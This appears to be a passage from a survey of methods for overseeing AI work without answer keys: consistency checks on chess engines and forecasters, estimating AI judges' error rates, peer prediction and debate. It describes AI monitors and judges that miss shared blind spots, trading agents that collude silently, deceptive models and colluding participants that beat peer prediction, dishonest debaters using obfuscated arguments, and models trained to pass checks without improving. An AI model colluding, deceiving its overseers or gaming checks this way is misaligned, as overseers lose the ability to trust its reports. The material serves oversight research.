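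Some testers now have a language model write several versions of a program and treat the output the versions agree on as correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, rank this as weaker evidence than agreement between programs that different people wrote. Trusting a verdict because several AI judges agree on it has the same weakness.

### Contradictions in a chess engine

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this kind of testing to AI systems that may be better than any human judge. They state the general rule as follows, where *f* is the AI system and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are inputs:

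P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ Q(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

P is a relation that a person can confirm between the inputs. If P holds, then Q must hold between the true answers, whatever they are. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the tester doesn't learn which.

Their main test case was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person, so nobody can say whether its evaluation of a single position is right. The rules of chess supply relations that even a beginner can confirm. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters. Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing either. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. It should also stay about the same when the player makes the move that the engine considers best. Leela's evaluations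 run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and Fluri and colleagues counted how often two evaluations that should match were far apart:

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
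| Players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%. Even someone who could never beat Leela can see that the two estimates can't both be right.

Fluri and colleagues measured the 6.1% on randomly generated positions without pawns, which masters rarely reach, so it is not an error rate for real games. The other three checks used positions from a database of games, and large contradictions were rarer there.

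Letting Leela search further ahead reduced failures, though less than one might expect. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger. In one run, 0.09% of the positions it produced had evaluations more than 0.75 apart, compared with 0.01% of random positions. The algorithm was worse than random sampling at finding small contradictions. Deliberate search is therefore a good way for an overseer to find rare and serious errors, but it doesn't measure how common those errors are in normal use.

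### Forecasts about events that have not happened

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, but people can use the laws of probability to check related forecasts against one another before then. For example, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, which is now long obsolete, for both probabilities in 175 pairs of questions. In 10.9% of the pairs, the total was off by more than 0.2. On a harder check, based on Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities, 58.8% of the cases exceeded the same threshold.

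Different checks need a common unit before anyone can compare them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the profit that a bettor could make from the contradictions. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents. Each ticket pays a dollar if that party wins. The bettor takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so they make at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues used a more refined version of this bet, in which the guaranteed profit from probabilities *p* for an event and *q* for its negation is

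−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. For *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6 it is about 0.01, the chosen threshold for failing a check. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. One of their ten checks requires that the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equals the probability that both happen. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation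 check, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so consistency on that check was not a reliable guide to accuracy. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation may exist only because better models do better at both.

Newer models are much more consistent when they consider related questions together. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on two checks that compare the possible outcomes of a single event. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models generally obey the basic rules of probability within a single dialogue, but models that answer without reasoning do not.

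The results are worse when each question is asked separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 (November 2025) with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22 (root mean squared error). For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the sum was typically off by about 0.47.

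The form of the question also seems to matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities in one fixed format and concluded that it had a consistent internal model of probability. The benchmark's own tests used inferences with the word "probably", and their results contradict that conclusion.

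### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who took Madrid's weather for London's could give perfectly consistent probabilities of rain and still be wrong most of the time. One who answered 50% to every question would pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks while knowing nothing at all. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) identifies a similar loophole in tests of logical reasoning. Let *p*(φ) be the probability that a model affirms a conclusion φ, and *p*(¬φ) the probability that it affirms the opposite. A common measure of contradiction is

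max(0, *p*(φ) + *p*(¬φ) − 1).

A model that affirms φ with probability 0.1 and its opposite with probability 0.2 gets a perfect score of 0, but only because it rarely affirms anything.

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a coherent picture of the world. That is plausible for a system that has never seen the checks, but developers already train models to give coherent probabilities, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several such projects. A model trained on a set of checks may learn to pass them without getting better at the task. This is a specification gap, a difference between what people want and what the test measures.

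Some early experiments suggest that a model can become more consistent on some checks without improving on others or becoming more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on a check that asks the same question in different words. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to remove any profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

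Yuan and colleagues use an invented election to show why removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, since anyone who wins by five points has also won by at least one. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

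The same thing happened with real forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, a language model with no special training removed every contradiction it was given but made the Brier score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the forecasts. This model removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

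Consistency and accuracy can therefore improve together, but Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on events whose outcomes they knew. Nobody could do that part of the training for a task without human precedent whose results never become clear.

### Who decides which relations should hold

Mathematicians have proved that sin *x* = sin(π − *x*), so answers that violate this relation must include an error. Relations about language are less certain. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a project that collected 191 metamorphic relations from research on language processing. One is that rewording a text should not change a model's answer about it. The researchers implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other models, all now old. On average, the models failed 18% of the tests.

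The researchers then examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged that only about 62% were real errors. In others, the rewording had changed the meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable. If those 937 were typical, the true rate of detected errors was nearer 11%. Terragni also notes that researchers still have to work out relations for systems of AI agents. One suggested relation is that the order in which a system calls its agents should not affect the final answer, but this holds only under certain conditions.

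*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) separates relations that a correct program must satisfy from relations that its users merely expect. Required relations are useful for verification because a program that breaks one contains a fault. Expected relations help with validation, since a program that breaks one does something other than what its users want. For an originated task, most relations are likely to be expectations, and the overseer may find that the expectation was wrong.

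Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what someone could point to in defense of a test's verdict. For example, two testers might each write a test that requires a program to report that 1900 was not a leap year. One takes this answer from the written calendar rule, and the other relies on a language model's recall. The tests look identical, but only the first tester can cite the rule to someone who disagrees.

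Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the test oracle or acted as one. Just over half used no specification to reach verdicts, and 17 relied mainly on what the model had learned in training. Mughal and Bilal ranked these sources by argument, not by measured error rates. In one study, the language model worked out the metamorphic relations itself. People may want to use this approach for an originated task because they may not know which relations to require. If the same model does the work and writes the relations, a misunderstanding of the work's purpose could affect both.

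### Three checks for the agent-market monitor

The overseer of the agent-market monitor could write relations without knowing which episodes of trading were harmful. Suppose that for each episode the monitor gives a probability that the agents' joint behaviour did harm. Three relations seem reasonable:

- If the overseer gives the agents new names and changes nothing else, the probability stays the same.
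- The probability of harm during a day is at least as high as the probability for any hour of that day. If the monitor gives 30% for one hour and 20% for the whole day, at least one figure is wrong.
- If the overseer adds messages to the record in which the agents agree to keep prices high, the probability does not fall.

The relation between an hour and a day follows from the laws of probability. The relation about names is an expectation, and it would be wrong if some of the agents had colluded before and the monitor correctly used that history. The overseer could test all three relations on thousands of recorded episodes and search deliberately for the worst violations, as Fluri and colleagues did.

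The monitor could still satisfy all three checks and miss serious harm. Suppose it detects collusion only from messages, but the trading agents have learned to keep prices high just by watching one another's prices, and customers overpay for months. The monitor gives a 1% probability of harm to every hour of this, and also to the whole day. It still gives 1% when the agents have new names. If the overseer adds an incriminating message, the probability goes up, as it should, so the monitor passes every check.

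An overseer who thought of silent collusion could add another relation by deleting the messages from an episode the monitor has flagged, leaving the prices unchanged, and requiring the probability to stay high. It should stay high only if high prices count as harm even when the agents never agreed on them, so the overseer would have to settle that question before using the check.

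## Estimating how often judges err without an answer key

The overseer of the agent-market monitor could have two other AI systems review its alerts. Each reviewer flags the alerts it finds flawed, for instance because the trading they describe did no harm, and passes the rest. A disagreement shows that one reviewer is wrong but not which, and when they agree, both may be wrong. Even so, statisticians have since the 1970s used latent-class models to estimate judges' error rates from their pattern of agreement, without knowing any of the correct answers. These estimates depend on some strong assumptions.

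### Two tests and two groups of patients

Doctors face the same difficulty with a new diagnostic test. Finding out for certain who has the disease may be expensive or dangerous, so they compare the new test with a standard one that is also sometimes wrong. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of both tests at once.

Suppose doctors give two tests to everyone in one group. Each person tests positive on both, on the first only, on the second only or on neither. The shares of people with each result add up to 1, so only three of the four are independent. There are five unknowns: the rate of disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. A second group with a different rate of disease supplies three more independent numbers and adds only one unknown, its rate of disease, for a total of six numbers and six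 unknowns.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- The two groups have different rates of disease.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.
- The tests err independently once the person's true condition is fixed. If one test misses a patient, the other is no more likely than usual to miss that patient too.

Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less suited to their own example, which compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. It used results from 555 people in a school district in the American South and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Researchers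 had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these cases and the Tine test 3.3%, which is close to the model's estimates, though this comparison doesn't check the estimates of false alarms.

With three tests, one group is enough, because it supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene had already published a version for many judges in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their procedure starts with a rough guess at each right answer, such as the majority answer. It uses the guesses to estimate how often each judge errs, then improves the guesses by giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

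### Two reviewers of the monitor's alerts

For the agent-market monitor, the alerts take the place of patients and the AI reviewers take the place of tests. Suppose the overseer gives both reviewers two batches of alerts, from markets where the monitor seems to do badly and well, and gets these shares:

| | Both flag | Only reviewer 1 flags | Only reviewer 2 flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
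| Batch A | 0.3625 | 0.1375 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Batch B | 0.0765 | 0.1035 | 0.0485 | 0.7715 |

Let θ be the share of flawed alerts in a batch, and let *s* and *c* be a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The reviewer flags a share *s* of the flawed alerts and a share 1 − *c* of the sound ones, which comes to

θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*) + θJ, where J = *s* + *c* − 1.

J measures how well the reviewer separates flawed alerts from sound ones. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flags at random.

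Reviewer 1 flags 50% of batch A and 18% of batch B. Since 1 − *c* is the same in both batches, the difference must come from the flaw rates, so J₁(θ_A − θ_B) = 0.32. Reviewer 2 flags 42.5% of batch A and 12.5% of batch B, so J₂(θ_A − θ_B) = 0.30.

The overseer can also calculate how much more often both reviewers flag the same alert than they would by chance. If their flags in batch A were unrelated, both would flag 0.5 × 0.425 = 0.2125 of the alerts. They both flag 0.3625, an excess of 0.15. In batch B the excess is 0.054. When the reviewers' errors are independent, the excess arises only because some alerts are flawed and others are not, and it equals θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂.

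Subtracting the excess in batch B from the excess in batch A gives

J₁J₂(θ_A − θ_B)(1 − θ_A − θ_B) = 0.096.

Multiplying the two differences in flag rates gives

J₁J₂(θ_A − θ_B)² = 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096.

So θ_A − θ_B equals 1 − θ_A − θ_B, which means θ_A is 0.5. The excess of 0.15 in batch A then gives J₁J₂ = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, and (θ_A − θ_B)² is 0.096/0.6 = 0.16. The flaw rate in batch B is therefore either 0.1 or 0.9.

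The table fits flaw rates of 0.1 and 0.9 in batch B equally well. If the rate were 0.9, both reviewers would be more likely to flag a sound alert than a flawed one. The overseer has to assume that they are better than that, as Hui and Walter's method also requires. With a flaw rate of 0.1, reviewer 1 has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, and reviewer 2 has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

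The overseer could use these figures to calculate, for example, that only 2.3% of the batch A alerts that neither reviewer flagged are flawed, and might then decide to act on all of those alerts.

### Flaws that neither reviewer can see

Now suppose that both reviewers treat 20% of flawed alerts exactly like sound ones, perhaps because both learned the same mistaken idea about why prices move together. If the true flaw rates are 0.625 in batch A and 0.125 in batch B, the other flawed alerts make up 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 of batch A and 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 of batch B, so every number in the table stays the same.

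Reviewer 1's true sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, because it flags hidden flaws only as often as it wrongly flags sound alerts. Reviewer 2's is 0.65. Among the batch A alerts that neither reviewer flagged, about 27% are flawed, not 2.3%.

The overseer could not detect this from the data. Reviewing more alerts would only reduce the random error in the table, and a third reviewer with the same blind spot would fit the model perfectly. Any hidden share from zero to one half, not just 20%, fits the table, and at one half every alert in batch A is flawed.

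A latent-class model sorts the alerts into the two hidden groups that best explain the pattern of agreement. In this example the groups are alerts that look flawed and alerts that look sound, but the overseer has mistaken them for alerts that are flawed and alerts that are sound. Spencer (2008) analyses this mistake in the paper *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, he shows that the model never overestimates the judges' error rates if their verdicts depend on the truth only through the hidden groups and the judges are no worse than chance at telling those groups apart. The reviewers in the example meet both conditions.

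Spencer compares several published estimates with what researchers found when they did have a reliable reference. One set of data covers 666 people who took three tests for hearing loss:

| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
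| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

In another case, closer to a shared blind spot, researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland whether they had ever had a failing or very low grade, wording the question three different ways, and compared the answers with the university's records. The latent-class model estimated that 2.1% of those with such a grade denied it in answer to the first question, but the records showed that 26.2% did. People who have forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not admit it, will probably leave it out however the question is worded.

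Statisticians have applied Hui and Walter's method to criminal trials, with the judge and the jury as the two tests and burglary and car theft as the two groups. They used 411 American trials from the 1950s in which the judge had reported what verdict they would have given. The model estimated that judges would convict none of the innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Spencer also points out that "guilty" can mean either that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence was strong enough to convict. The model does not determine whether it is an error to acquit someone who committed the crime when the evidence was too weak. An overseer without a settled criterion has the same problem deciding what counts as a flaw.

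Some recent papers on AI judges are careful about what the hidden quantity represents. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a latent model to panels of language models and describes the hidden quantity as a preference the panel shares, using true labels only to test the results. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates the sensitivity and specificity of automated judges, but ties the hidden truth to labels from human judges, which keeps it close to what people mean by right and wrong as long as people can do the labelling.

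### Language models make the same mistakes

The example depended on both reviewers sharing a blind spot, and there is good evidence that language models do share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, did so on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Replacing the monitor's reviewers with more accurate ones might therefore reduce errors but make it less safe to assume that the reviewers err independently.

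A majority vote has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes did not show which model was right.

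Evaluators also often put the same question to one model several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this adds. They had seven fairly small open models judge whether an answer to a reasoning problem was correct, ten times for each answer, and collected 52,500 judgments in all. Human labels supplied the truth, but the latent-class models did not use them. If two judgments of the same item have correlation ρ, then N judgments are worth

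N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the largest model ρ was about 0.72, so ten judgments were worth 1.34 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments were never worth more than 1.81.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent-class model, which assumes the ten judgments are independent. They fitted it in 42 settings that combined the seven models with three prompts and two sets of questions. In every setting, the latent-class model's 95% interval for how often the judge accepts wrong answers missed the true rate, and its estimate of the judge's total error rate was too low. A judge that makes a mistake usually makes it all ten times. Because the latent-class model assumes independence, it can't account for these repeated mistakes, and ten matching verdicts lead it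 to estimate that the judge is nearly always right.

The researchers address this with a model that has an extra parameter for the correlation and needs at least five judgments per item. On the balanced questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers about 90% of the time. But the intervals averaged 0.53 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the standard model, so they often did little to narrow down the rate. At very high correlations, even the improved model underestimated the error rate. In simulations with a total error rate of 0.25, a correlation of 0.9 and ten judgments per item, its estimate was typically about 0.06.

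One of the three prompts withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. With that prompt, none of the seven models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the harder questions. The overseer had to rule out this case by assumption when choosing a flaw rate of 0.1 over 0.9. The latent-class model relies on the same assumption, and in these settings it ranked answers in the wrong order. Stronger judges would have done better, but the overseer has no direct way to check whether the reviewers are better or worse than chance.

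### Error rates that do not carry over

When people can label some of the work, they can measure a judge's error rates directly. If a judge flags a share *f* of all outputs, the true flaw rate is

θ = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and shows why evaluators need it. In its example, a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge would give a score of 60% to a system that is right half of the time, and would give too low a score to any system that is right more than 75% of the time. The uncorrected scores therefore make good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

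Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that measuring *s* and *c* once and using them for every system the judge grades can reverse a ranking. They cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, and between 18% and 48% on the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length was the cause, but an agent whose runs resemble the long ones will get a worse grade than it deserves.

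If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity for a given agent are *s*\* and *c*\*, the corrected flaw rate is wrong by

[θ(*s*\* − *s*) + (1 − θ)(*c* − *c*\*)] / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose evaluators have measured *s* = *c* = 0.9. Agent X fails 40% of its tasks, but its runs are long and the judge passes only 70% of its successes. The judge flags 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of its runs, which the correction turns into an estimated failure rate of 55%. Agent Y fails 50% of its tasks, and the judge grades it as accurately as expected, so its corrected estimate is 50% and it wrongly appears more reliable than X.

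In a simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the correction using the judge's exact average error rates. It still failed to produce the right ranking in any of 250 trials, and its largest error was about 25 percentage points. Asking the judge more often does not always help, because a majority vote makes a judge more reliable where it is usually right but less reliable where it is usually wrong.

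The same difficulty affects Hui and Walter's second assumption. The method needs two batches with different flaw rates but the same reviewer error rates, and when flaw rates differ, reviewer error rates often do too. A market where the monitor makes more mistakes is probably harder to understand, so the reviewers may also do worse there.

Ameur and colleagues prefer random audits, in which people label a random sample of the agent's own runs, chosen with known probabilities. If each run has a one in ten chance of being audited, each disagreement between the human label and the predicted one counts ten times, to represent similar runs that were not audited. This method kept the largest error in the four-agent simulation below 0.3 percentage points, and it works even when the judge is poor. Three judges can also give an estimate without human labels, but only if their errors are independent.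 Their verdicts cannot show how far the errors depart from independence, so evidence about that has to come from outside the panel.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators want to use very few and have an AI judge do the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much an AI judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed.

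Their evaluator has the judge's verdict on a large number of answers and the true verdict on a small random sample of *n*. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over the large set, then adds the average difference between the true scores and the judge's scores in the sample. This removes the judge's bias. The random error that remains depends on ρ, now the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. With the best weighting, the *n* labels are worth at most

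*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, however many verdicts the judge gives. For scores of right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model gets the answer right. In that case, a judge can at best double the value of the labels. An evaluation that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 500.

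An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100. The most useful such judge catches all ten of the model's errors, so its ten wrong verdicts are all rejections of correct answers, and half of its rejections are false. Its ρ² is about 0.44, which makes each expert label as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge.

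A judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still save no labels. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts are right 82% of the time and its average score is exactly correct, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

Without expert labels, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades two models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. Each extra right answer contradicts the judge, so A scores 95 and B, the more accurate model, scores 90. Manheim's doctors made the same mistake when they marked down software that detected more cancers than they did.

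Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on two benchmarks with models from 2024 and earlier. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and was often well below two. When the judge gave probabilities, the saving could slightly exceed a factor of two for a model slightly weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for one stronger than the judge. The limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. Judges can therefore save far more labels on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

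The limit applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to reduce random error. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for the judge's error rates and keep the estimate within it. This cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

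All these methods make true labels go further, so they do not help an overseer who has none.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction needs no true labels. Researchers developed it to encourage people to report honestly when nobody can check what they say, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, then tries to predict one participant's answer, the target, before and after it reads the answer of another participant, the source. The source earns

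log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 10% at first and 40% after reading the source's answer, the source earns log 4, or about 1.39 points. If the source's answer is misleading and the probability falls to 5%, the source loses about 0.69 points. The participants take turns as source and target, and the method ranks them by their average score as sources. The expert can also earn points for giving high probabilities to what the targets wrote, and it does best by reporting its real predictions.

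The reasoning is that someone who understands a hard problem can often guess how others will get it wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it can't help anyone predict a good answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if all the models have the same prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. In this equilibrium, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

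They regard the shared prior as unrealistic, since developers train models on different data. A second theorem replaces it with large and varied groups of participants and experts, whose beliefs come from the same population. Each group needs at least

(16K/ε) log(K/ε + |A|/δ)

members. K measures how strongly one answer can bear on another and how far the models' beliefs differ, ε is the most that a liar could still gain, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 5, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, that means about 3,900 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence from a trial and not a consequence of the theorem.

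In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The second round also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

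Peer prediction was also good at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. A weak expert helps because it can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points.

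The advantage can disappear with stronger experts. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores of individual answers matched their correctness. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while an ordinary judge of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer can find the right expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, but would then have to assume that the choice also suits the new task.

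The theorems cover a single participant who lies and do not rule out collusion. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored better than honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a smaller expert, though not reliably when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe, so it can reward an error that honest participants share. Suppose every reviewer of the agent-market monitor overlooks silent collusion, as the monitor did in the earlier example. Each reviewer's sincere verdict of "no harm" then helps the expert predict the others' verdicts. A reviewer that noticed the high prices and reported harm would lose points for making the others' verdicts look less likely, unless its answer also helped the expert see why the others would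 miss the harm.

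## Using argument and division of labour to help weaker judges

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how often a judge errs, but they don't make the judge more accurate. An overseer who can't do a piece of work may still be able to make the judge's decision easier. The judge could check small parts of the work, read a critic's objections to it, or hear two AI systems debate it.

### Splitting a claim into small checks

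A conference organiser may not be able to follow how an AI built a schedule, but can easily check whether it puts a speaker in two rooms at once. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses this example to work out when small checks justify accepting a claim. The organiser picks which requirements to check at random, so the AI can't steer the checks away from a conflict. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

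Suppose there are 50 requirements and a bad schedule breaks ten of them. It has an 80% chance of passing one random check, but only a 4.4% chance of passing 14 in a row. If it breaks only one requirement, it passes 14 checks 75% of the time. The organiser would need 149 random checks to bring that below 5%, about three times the work of going through the whole list. More checks also make a sound schedule more likely to fail. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a sound schedule fails 13% of the time with 14 checks and 78% of the time with 149.

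Arguments are harder to divide among judges than schedules are. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### One debate, step by step

Random checks are inefficient when flaws are rare, so in a debate a second AI has the job of finding them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. In an example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI writes a large change to a program, another reviews it, and the judge is a person who doesn't read the whole change. The debate could go like this:

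1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out one step, which calls a library of existing code, and says the library doesn't behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

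The judge looks up the version number, and that decides the debate.

A lie is supposed to be harder to defend than to expose. If the code has a bug, the coder must say something false to defend it. Under questioning, the coder has to support that falsehood with others about smaller and smaller details, until one is small enough for the judge to check. The reviewer only has to keep pointing to the false claim. If the code is sound, the reviewer's objection is false and is hard to defend for the same reason.

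Debate could save the judge a lot of work. Suppose two debaters disagree about a computation with 1,048,576 steps. One debater states what the computation had produced by the halfway point, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing time can in principle use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument.

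### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and in *Debate update* they report a way to cheat that they couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one subclaim is then almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

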